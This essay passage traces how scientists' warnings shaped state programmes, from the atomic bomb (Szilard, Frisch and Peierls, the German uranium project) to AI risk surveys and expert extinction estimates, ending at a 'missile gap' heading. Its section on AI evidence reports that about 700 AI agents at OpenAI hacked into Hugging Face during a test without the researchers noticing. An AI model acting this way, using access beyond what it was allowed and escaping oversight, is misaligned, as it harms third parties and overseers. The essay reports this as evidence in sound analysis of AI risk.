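# How scientists' warnings about dangerous technologies shape government programmes

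## What a warning to government is, and the cases used here

Scientists have several times warned governments that a technology that did not yet exist, or that few people had noticed, might do great harm. In the best-known case, physicists who had fled fascist Europe warned the United States in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Scientists also advised governments early on about germ weapons, the hydrogen bomb and genetic engineering, and since 2023 researchers have been warning governments about artificial intelligence (AI). In response, some governments ordered a study, some built the weapon, some prepared defences and some limited the research.

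The people who give such a warning seldom decide what comes of it. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who pressed hardest in 1939, and his fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner feared that German scientists would build an atomic bomb first and that Hitler would use it. Their warning, which reached President Roosevelt in a letter from Albert Einstein, prompted the first of the decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Yet according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, Germany was little nearer to an atomic weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. The warning had been about Germany, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped its bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

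### Warnings and programmes

An early warning is a statement by researchers to a government that a technology may do great harm, made before the technology exists or before many people have recognised the danger. In March 1940, for example, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, told the British government that a uranium bomb might release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They added that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). Nobody had built such a bomb, and most physicists who had considered one thought it was not feasible.

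The definition leaves out warnings about a harm already under way. Rick Korzekwa's *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (AI Impacts, 2020) searched for historical cases of early action against a danger. It excluded the geochemist Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol because Patterson was trying to stop an existing problem from getting worse.

A state programme is work that a government pays for and directs in response to a warning. It can take four forms:

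- Study, in which the government finds out whether the danger is real. The US Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, looked into the state of uranium research and recommended modest funding. It was an advisory committee, a body that assesses a matter for a government but does not decide it.
- Development, in which the government builds the technology, usually to have it before a rival does. The Manhattan Project at its peak employed about a thousandth of the American population, by the reckoning of Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.
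- Defence, in which the government protects people against the technology in someone else's hands, as the United States tried to do with civil defence during the Cold War.
- Restraint, in which the government limits research, building or use. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules on the gene-splicing experiments that it funded.

In practice these overlap. American study of uranium turned into development within about two years. Defence and development can be even harder to separate. Frisch and Peierls feared that German scientists might have had the same idea, and they saw no shelter that would withstand the weapon. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb* (2013) recounts, they thought "the most effective reply" to an enemy with such a bomb would be a counter-threat with a similar one. On that reasoning, a country defends itself against the bomb by building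 one. The reasoning also depends on a race belief, which is the belief that a rival is already building the technology and may finish first.

### The technologies

The atomic bomb depends on fission. At the end of 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Frisch and his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, worked out the basic theory within weeks. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc².

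A single fission releases very little energy by everyday standards, but it also releases neutrons, usually two in Gosling's account, which can split more nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. Let k be the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. One initial fission then leads to k² fissions in the second generation and kⁿ in the nth. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles every generation, and after 80 doublings a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei have split, close to the number in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes a tiny fraction of a second.

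More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) that can. A bomb also needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the metal blows itself apart before much of it has split. The builder must therefore concentrate the uranium-235, and since the two isotopes are chemically identical, no chemical process will separate them. Gosling reports that one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram. Separation eventually took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to Ord. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, a different element that sustains a chain reaction. A reactor converts some uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can then extract.

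The last idea is critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material (material such as uranium-235 or plutonium) that sustains a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus, and k stays below 1. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface by four but its volume by eight, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The size at which k reaches 1 depends on the material, its shape and what surrounds it. European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* gives the critical mass as 46.7 kg for a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal and 16.8 kg for one inside a steel shell that reflects neutrons back. For the plutonium most commonly used in bombs, the figures are 10 kg and 4.5 kg. In 1939 nobody knew these numbers, which mattered because an aircraft can carry a bomb with some kilograms of uranium in it, but not one with many tons.

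Warnings about AI use some specialised terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research better or faster.

### The cases

| Year | Who warned or advised | Government | Programme that followed |
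|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Szilard, Einstein, Teller and Wigner | United States | Study, then development of the atomic bomb |
| 1939 | Nuclear physicists in Germany | Germany | A secret fission project in the war office, which produced no bomb |
| 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Britain | Study by the MAUD Committee, then development |
| 1942 | Biologists on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences | United States | Defence against germ weapons, and development of them |
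| 1949 | The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer | United States | Development of the hydrogen bomb, against their advice |
| 1974 | Molecular biologists led by Paul Berg | United States | Restraint on gene-splicing experiments |
| 2023 onwards | AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Britain, the United States and others | At first mainly study, in new AI safety institutes |

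The British work later merged with the Manhattan Project (American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, 2025), so two of these rows cover work that led to the same bombs. The AI row begins in 2023, when the first international AI Safety Summit was held in November and the British and American institutes were launched (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*).

### How far such cases can teach

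Seven rows are not a sample of anything. They are the cases that people remember, and people remember them largely because something followed.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why the choice of cases matters in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Her example is the belief that developing countries grow faster when their governments suppress trade unions. Scholars had based it on fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, where governments did keep labour under control. Geddes scored countries from 1, where unions organised freely, to 4, where they were illegal, wholly under state control or subject to severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across a much wider set of developing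 countries, the figure fell to 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries, which earlier scholars had not checked, had suppressed their unions just as often.

The same mistake is easy to make with Szilard's warning. It had a famous signatory, a go-between who knew the President, and a frightening enemy to point to. These advantages may have won it a hearing, but other warnings with the same advantages may have gone nowhere, and a study of successful warnings alone would miss them. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) argues that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their cases. Even if we care only about the bomb, explaining why Roosevelt acted still depends on a comparison with leaders who did not.

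The obvious remedy is to look for warnings that failed. Korzekwa tried something close to this for AI Impacts. He wanted cases in which people had acted against a severe and complex danger a decade or more ahead, with little feedback and little support from other scientists. He searched, asked colleagues and offered a bounty for leads. None of the 20 leads he assessed scored as high as Szilard, at 7.24 out of 10, though antibiotic resistance came close at 7.11. The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which he scored for comparison, got 5.70. His list includes predictions that failed, such as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. The scores deserve little weight, since Korzekwa rated the cases alone, spent about half an hour on each and called his ratings highly subjective. It is more informative that close parallels to Szilard were hard to find, even with a bounty on offer.

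In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in public health and the environment in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a danger that did not exist. They confirmed four as false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored.

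That is useful evidence against the view that most warnings are hysteria, but four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out false. A case counted only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist. This excludes false warnings that every government ignored and those that led only to further study, which Hansen and Tickner did not treat as regulation. They were looking for needless regulation, so their count would also leave out a weapon that a government built because it wrongly believed a rival was ahead, which may be the most expensive kind of false alarm about dangerous technologies.

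The bomb is a single case, but Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one. This makes it something of a natural experiment, because the physics was the same everywhere while the governments, budgets and managers differed. He suggests reading the history as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than as a map of one's own. The five attempts were not independent, however, since Britain sent its results to the United States and Soviet spies took information from both.

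Writers on AI have still drawn heavily on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and policy reports in English, and followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that did not engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

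Hatz sorted the 43 into four problem areas. Early warnings fall under what she calls early development and governance, which covers the years from the discovery of fission to the first failed plans for international control. There she reports Katja Grace's judgement that Szilard's efforts to prevent a catastrophe had limited or ambiguous success at best. Work on international security draws on deterrence theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose that rival powers could deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by being able to attack the infrastructure it would need. Much of the writing on international institutions is about whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Writers on domestic safety regulation draw on the example of nuclear power stations, and some would require AI developers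 to show, as nuclear operators must, that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Her central finding is that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ: AI is general-purpose software, and private companies build most of it. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help an analyst say exactly how the situations diverge. It also offers cautionary lessons, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. And it makes radical proposals, such as handing AI over to an international body, harder to dismiss, because serious people proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1940s.

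This finding is about how authors use the analogy, and Hatz's selection rules made it more likely. A sceptic who dismissed the comparison in a few paragraphs and recommended nothing would not have been among the 43. The cautionary use seems the strongest of those she describes, because it requires the least resemblance between the two technologies. But to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, one has to know which feature of the nuclear case made the policy work there. That is hard to establish, and Hatz repeats the objection of two of her authors, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, that the nuclear case is a sample of one.

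## Estimating whether the technology is possible and how soon

A researcher who fears a new technology first has to estimate whether it is possible and how soon it could arrive, in a way that other people can check. The researcher has to state the inputs, say how uncertain they are, and name a result that would prove the estimate wrong.

The most famous warning did little to estimate whether an atomic bomb was possible or how soon it could be built. In the first of *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein wrote that physicists could almost certainly set up a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that extremely powerful bombs would follow. One such bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft.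 Einstein separated what he was sure of from what he was not, but he gave no weight or date for a bomb, and no test.

In a memorandum for Briggs's committee that October, Szilard, who probably drafted the letter, supplied much of what was missing. *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939) proposed embedding 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in about 100 tonnes of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons down, which helps them to split uranium-235, but it also absorbs some of them, and nobody knew how many. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist working with him in New York, had designed two experiments to find out. If graphite absorbed many neutrons, the large experiment was bound to fail and there was no need to start it. If it absorbed very few, everyone would want to start at once. If the result fell in between, they would have to build the large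 experiment and risk failure. The graphite would cost about $33,000 and the oxide about $100,000, and they could return most of the material afterwards. Szilard argued that even a failure would be useful, because it would show that no other country could get a chain reaction by such simple means in the near future.

Fermi's graphite reactor worked in Chicago in December 1942. But a test can mislead if the measurements behind it are wrong. According to Ord, British and German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out as a moderator. The Americans corrected the British mistake, but the Germans never found theirs.

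### The Frisch–Peierls calculation

Szilard was describing a reactor, but around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what fast neutrons would do in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass a few months earlier without putting any numbers into it. The technical part of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum supplies the numbers, and a reader can follow the calculation with a pocket calculator.

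1. Physicists express the chance that a neutron will split a nucleus as a target area, called the fission cross-section (σ). Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ cm², or 10 barns, a barn being 10⁻²⁴ cm². They had no measurement for fast neutrons in uranium-235, and reasoned that almost every collision would cause fission.
2. The average distance that a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre. They took the metal's density as 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which makes n about 3.8 × 10²² and the distance 2.6 cm.
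3. They assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons and that neutrons do not bounce off nuclei. Gains from fission then balance losses through the surface when the sphere's radius is 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
4. A sphere of that radius and density weighs about 600 grams.
5. For the energy released before the bomb blows itself apart, they gave E = 0.2M(r²/τ²)(√(r/r₀) − 1). Here M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. They put τ at 4 billionths of a second. A sphere of twice the critical radius weighs 4.7 kg, and the formula gives 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, about a tenth of all the fission energy in it.

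They equated this last figure, for a 5 kg bomb, with several thousand tons of dynamite. A 1 kg bomb, the size they suggested, would release about 500 times less energy, equivalent to only about ten tons. The 1,000 tons in their summary for officials therefore corresponds to a bomb between 1 and 5 kg, though they did not say so.

Against the true figure of about 46 kg for a bare sphere, they were too low by a factor of more than 75. (Figures nearer 50 kg usually refer to slightly less pure metal. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025) traces a value of 49 kg to uranium that was 93.71 per cent uranium-235.)

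The worst input was the fission cross-section (σ). *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) gives the modern value as 1.2 barns. Chadwick suspects that a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns misled them, because it counted every kind of collision in natural uranium, not only fission. The critical radius is proportional to 1/σ and the mass to the cube of the radius, so a value of σ eight times too large makes the estimated mass several hundred times too small. Correcting σ alone would have given more than 300 kg.

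Two other wrong inputs pushed the answer back up. The calculation left out the bouncing of neutrons off nuclei, which keeps them in the metal longer and gives them more chances to cause fission, and it used a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, which is too low for uranium metal. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) shows that Frisch could have got the factor of 0.8 from Peierls's approximate equation by assuming no bouncing and a fission cross-section twenty times the one then known. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends the 10 barns as a reasonable guess for its time.

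Frisch and Peierls were lucky to have assumed 10 barns. The American physicist Merle Tuve had already published measurements that implied about 0.4 barns, but they seem not to have known of them. In their formula, 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes, so the bomb would have had to be carried by boat, as Einstein had suggested. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, remembered Tuve's result when he saw the memorandum. He realised that 10 barns was far too high, but suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, because it was well below the area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. Frisch and Peierls had written down the number they used, so Chadwick could see what needed checking, and he set up a programme with Frisch at Liverpool to measure it.

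Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 0.6 kg, when it is 46 kg. They were still right that an aircraft could carry the bomb, because it could carry a bomb with either critical mass. Cameron Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the estimate far too low but the analysis "fundamentally sound". The error mattered more for their schedule. They calculated that 100,000 separation tubes would yield 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, or a critical mass every six days. At 46 kg, the same plant would have needed about 15 months. Their chosen method, thermal diffusion, also could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade.

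In the non-technical part of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as their one uncertainty, and said that a small amount of separated uranium would be enough to determine it. But they gave no range, and were "fairly confident" that it was about a pound.

Two committees improved on this in 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941), which examined the idea for the British government, described a bomb containing 25 lb of uranium-235. It admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because even the smallest bomb would take a great deal of time and money. The committee that advised Washington on uranium for the National Academy of Sciences (1941) gave a range of 2 to 100 kg, and explained its uncertainty more clearly than any other early estimate had. Experiments on ordinary uranium could be read as giving a fission cross-section of either about 3 barns or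 about 0.5, which implied a bare sphere of 26 kg or 720 kg respectively. A shield that reflected neutrons would halve the radius and so cut the mass to about an eighth. Tests on a fraction of a gram of separated uranium-235 would show which reading was right. The true cross-section lay between the two.

| Estimate | Uranium-235 | Explosive effect | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein, August 1939 | Perhaps too heavy for aircraft | Could destroy a port | No date |
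| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical mass 0.6 kg | Several thousand tons of dynamite from 5 kg | Several months to separate the uranium, at best |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | 11 kg in the bomb | 1,800 tons of TNT | End of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | Energy of 300 tons of TNT per kg | Three or four years |
| Hiroshima bomb, by Ord's figures | 64 kg of uranium, 80 per cent of it uranium-235 | About 13,000 tons of TNT | August 1945 |

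### How the experts erred

The optimists were wrong mainly about cost. The MAUD Committee thought that £5 million, then worth $20 million, would buy a separation plant able to supply three bombs a month. Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. At the end of the war they were producing enough for one bomb every two months. Ord puts the running cost per bomb at about 70 times the committee's figure. The American academicians expected the plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and warned that these were "only the roughest estimates". It cost at least $870 million, by his estimate.

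Other physicists underestimated what was possible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic scientist of the day, said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard said the remark provoked him into thinking of the chain reaction within days. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a critical mass for uranium of 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a neutron reflector. He had not considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. The same year Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose theory had identified uranium-235 as the isotope that splits most easily, said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory", but making it took only about 0.2 per cent of the national workforce.

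Ord concludes that confident dismissals by prominent experts are much weaker evidence than people suppose. This seems right about Rutherford, who offered no calculation that anyone could correct. He may not have believed what he said, since he privately warned a minister that nuclear energy might one day decide wars. But his remark is famous only because it was wrong, so Bohr and Perrin are more instructive. Bohr correctly said that separation would take an enormous industry, but he was wrong to think that no country could afford one. Perrin analysed a design that nobody needed to build. The American programme made a similar mistake when it assumed for two years that a bomb would use slow neutrons, until the British explained why such a bomb would fizzle.

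The scientists disagreed partly about what counts as caution. Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen and prepare for it. The American academicians used the word in Fermi's sense. They estimated the energy at 300 tons of TNT per kilogram but cut the destructive effect to 30 tons, because much of the energy would turn into heat. They called 30 tons the more conservative figure, although an official planning shelters would have wanted the higher one.

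Scientists continued to make large errors even as they gained experience. American scientists underestimated the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test by a factor of three, predicting 5 megatons instead of 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing.

### What anyone can measure about AI

Other groups can repeat some of the measurements used as evidence about AI, as they can with a nuclear cross-section. Evaluators can time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. They can also score models on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Developers can measure how much of their own research AI systems do, but outsiders can seldom check these figures.

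Incidents also provide evidence of what AI systems can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) at OpenAI, a leading developer, hacked into another company to solve a problem. The company was Hugging Face, and the researchers running the test did not know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. The incident shows that present systems can act outside a test without their developers noticing. It is weak evidence of how often a far more capable system would do so, or with what result.

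Some pieces of recursive self-improvement already work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. The same work cautions that such results do not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

AI has no equivalent of Peierls's formula, which let anyone recalculate the critical mass once somebody had measured the cross-section properly. Researchers have no accepted way to calculate from a benchmark score when people could lose control of AI, let alone the probability that it kills them, so they rely on judgement.

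### What researchers only judge

The best-known judgements come from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace's team asked some of them for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

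The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. According to a Hungarian report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in six AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the team analysed 1,580 of the replies. The median estimate had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

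These figures make it hard to call the worry a fringe view among people who publish on AI, but they are weaker as a measure of the danger. Grace's team thinks that the sample has too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less, and the answers were 21 months old when they were published. It is also unclear which way such a sample leans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that it may contain too many people optimistic about what the field can achieve. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience that chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question.

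*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The models' agreement with the survey is not independent evidence and should count for very little, because such models learn from what people have written, quite possibly including reports of the survey.

Forecasts of dates are even less reliable. In the 2024 round, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016, that date was 2061. But when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, respondents to the 2024 round gave 2098. A machine that outdoes people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and the team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The gap was more than 69 years in the 2023 round. Anyone who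 gives a minister one of the 2024 dates should also give the other.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies.

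Experts also differ widely over nearer and better-defined events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of experts, how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 81 per cent, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent.

In September 2026 the argument shifted to personal estimates, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving then gave figures, which Nautilus collected. *Will AI kill us all* adds a reported figure from Marcus Williams. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* covers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on the subject gives no percentage.

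| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Extinction | Within ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | No date, but mostly through actions in the next few to ten years | None | About 50% |
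| Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | No date | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certainty |

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, according to the American broadcaster TVW. The experts' estimates span nearly the whole range from zero to 100 per cent. Part of that spread is real disagreement, and part comes from answering different questions. For example, Williams's 70 per cent is consistent with a much lower overall figure if he expects governments to step in.

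### Signs of a weak estimate

The first thing to check in an estimate is whether it states its inputs. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". That is candid, but it gives critics no inputs to dispute. Suppose he had instead multiplied a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40 per cent chance that nobody could control it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. The answer would still be 10 per cent, but critics could dispute each of the three numbers, and new evidence might change one of them.

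A single figure without a range is another bad sign, especially when a small change in one input changes the answer a lot. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a pound of uranium, for example, depended on the cube of a number they had guessed.

Estimates often lose their dates and definitions when people repeat them. A Los Angeles Times article correctly gave Hubinger's time horizon as "within the next decade", but the summary above it said "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median view among surveyed researchers was "something like a 10% chance" that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question covered disempowerment as well as death, and did not include the condition about continuing to build. Forecasters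 can make the same mistake with their own results. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted the share of the panel who would say that rapid progress best described the world in 2030, and the institute corrected the wording after a critic objected.

A test is the hardest thing for a warner to supply. Irving does not expect the evidence to push his estimate below 10 per cent or above 90 before it is clear whether humanity has come through. The MAUD Committee could not test a bomb on a small scale either, but physicists could measure the cross-section on which the bomb depended. The nearest equivalent for AI is the sequence that Field and colleagues' interviewees described. If AI agents take over more and more of AI development and progress does not speed up, the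 case for an intelligence explosion gets weaker. A warner can say in advance how far progress would have to fall short of their expectations to change their mind.

A danger can be real even when the estimate is weak. Einstein's letter, for example, would fail most of these checks. But a weak estimate does limit how much a government should spend because of it. Szilard's memorandum is a good model. He told Briggs that nobody need spend anything on the large experiment until someone had measured the carbon.

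## Checking whether a rival is really building it

A sound estimate that a weapon is possible does not show whether anyone else is building it. A government that hears only that the weapon is possible can study the matter, prepare defences or try to agree limits with other countries. If it also believes that an enemy is working on the weapon and may finish first, waiting looks dangerous, limits look one-sided, and the warning becomes a case for building it. That belief about the enemy needs separate evidence, which physics cannot supply. Frisch and Peierls, working in Birmingham, could estimate a critical mass, but they had no way to calculate what Germany was spending.

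Researchers who lack evidence about a rival's work often assume that their counterparts abroad know what they know and have drawn the same conclusions. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the uranium laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. His argument also supported the faster American programme he already wanted.

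### The German uranium project

In 1939, Szilard and his fellow refugees had reasons to suspect that Germany was already working towards a bomb. Fission was a German discovery, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists of the day, had stayed in Germany. Einstein also wrote in his letter that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

Those who thought German scientists had gone to the authorities were right. In April 1939, more than three months before Einstein's letter, Paul Harteck, a chemist at Hamburg who advised the army, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to Army Ordnance, the office that developed German weapons. According to the text on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, they thought nuclear physics would probably yield an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use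 it would have "an unsurpassable advantage".

At about the same time, the Göttingen physicists Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle told the education ministry about the energy that fission might release. Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council, then called a meeting of experts. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) dates the meeting to 24 April, while Ord dates it to 29 April. In July, Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer company, which had uranium left over from making radium, also approached the army.

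Motives were mixed. Riehl saw a business opportunity, and Harteck said after the war that scientific research had no support in those days. Harteck and Groth argued that whoever came first would gain an enormous advantage. This argument requires no evidence about a rival, so a physicist in any country could have made it.

Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that German Army Ordnance took over the work around the outbreak of war, after several such letters, and had physicists who had been called up sent back to do it. The belief in a race was partly true at this stage, because Germany had a military office for fission before the United States had any programme.

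The project stayed small, however. By Popp and de Klerk's count, it employed fewer than 100 people at 22 institutes in 12 cities. It cost about 10 million marks ($2 million) over the whole war, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. In 1941 the army even called up ten of the younger staff at the project's main institute as soldiers.

In December 1941, with the war going badly, Army Ordnance had to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. Uranium failed that test, and the office withdrew from the project, which went back to the civilian research council. In June 1942, the month of Compton's memorandum, the armaments minister Albert Speer met the scientists and concluded that there would be no atomic bomb during the war. He put the money into the V-2 rocket, which cost 2 billion marks, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic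 Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

Historians still disagree about why the scientists did not press for more. Popp and de Klerk think the scientists avoided progress so that no politician would become interested in a bomb. Walker argues in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that they did what they could with what they had, but the state never made the industrial effort. He draws on conversations that British intelligence secretly recorded in 1945 at Farm Hall, an English country house where ten German scientists were interned. Heisenberg said there that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Others claimed that they had never wanted to succeed. This claim suited them after Hiroshima, and one of the ten, Erich Bagge, privately said it was absurd to claim this of them all. The dispute hardly matters for checking whether Germany was in a race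 to build the bomb, since on either account it had no bomb factories to find.

The first clues came in 1942. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) describes how the British intelligence officer R. V. Jones noticed fission papers in German journals that had reached London through neutral countries. The research dated from 1940 and 1941, but the authors had submitted it only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that Germany had kept the work secret while pursuing a bomb and no longer thought secrecy worthwhile.

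By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It had a source inside a German scientific publisher, it could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and it saw no sign of industrial plant. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. That February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them about the race in the past tense. Investigators following the Allied armies concluded in November that Germany had no bomb and would not soon get one, and confirmed this in the spring of 1945. Work on the American bomb continued throughout, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project.

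### The missile gap

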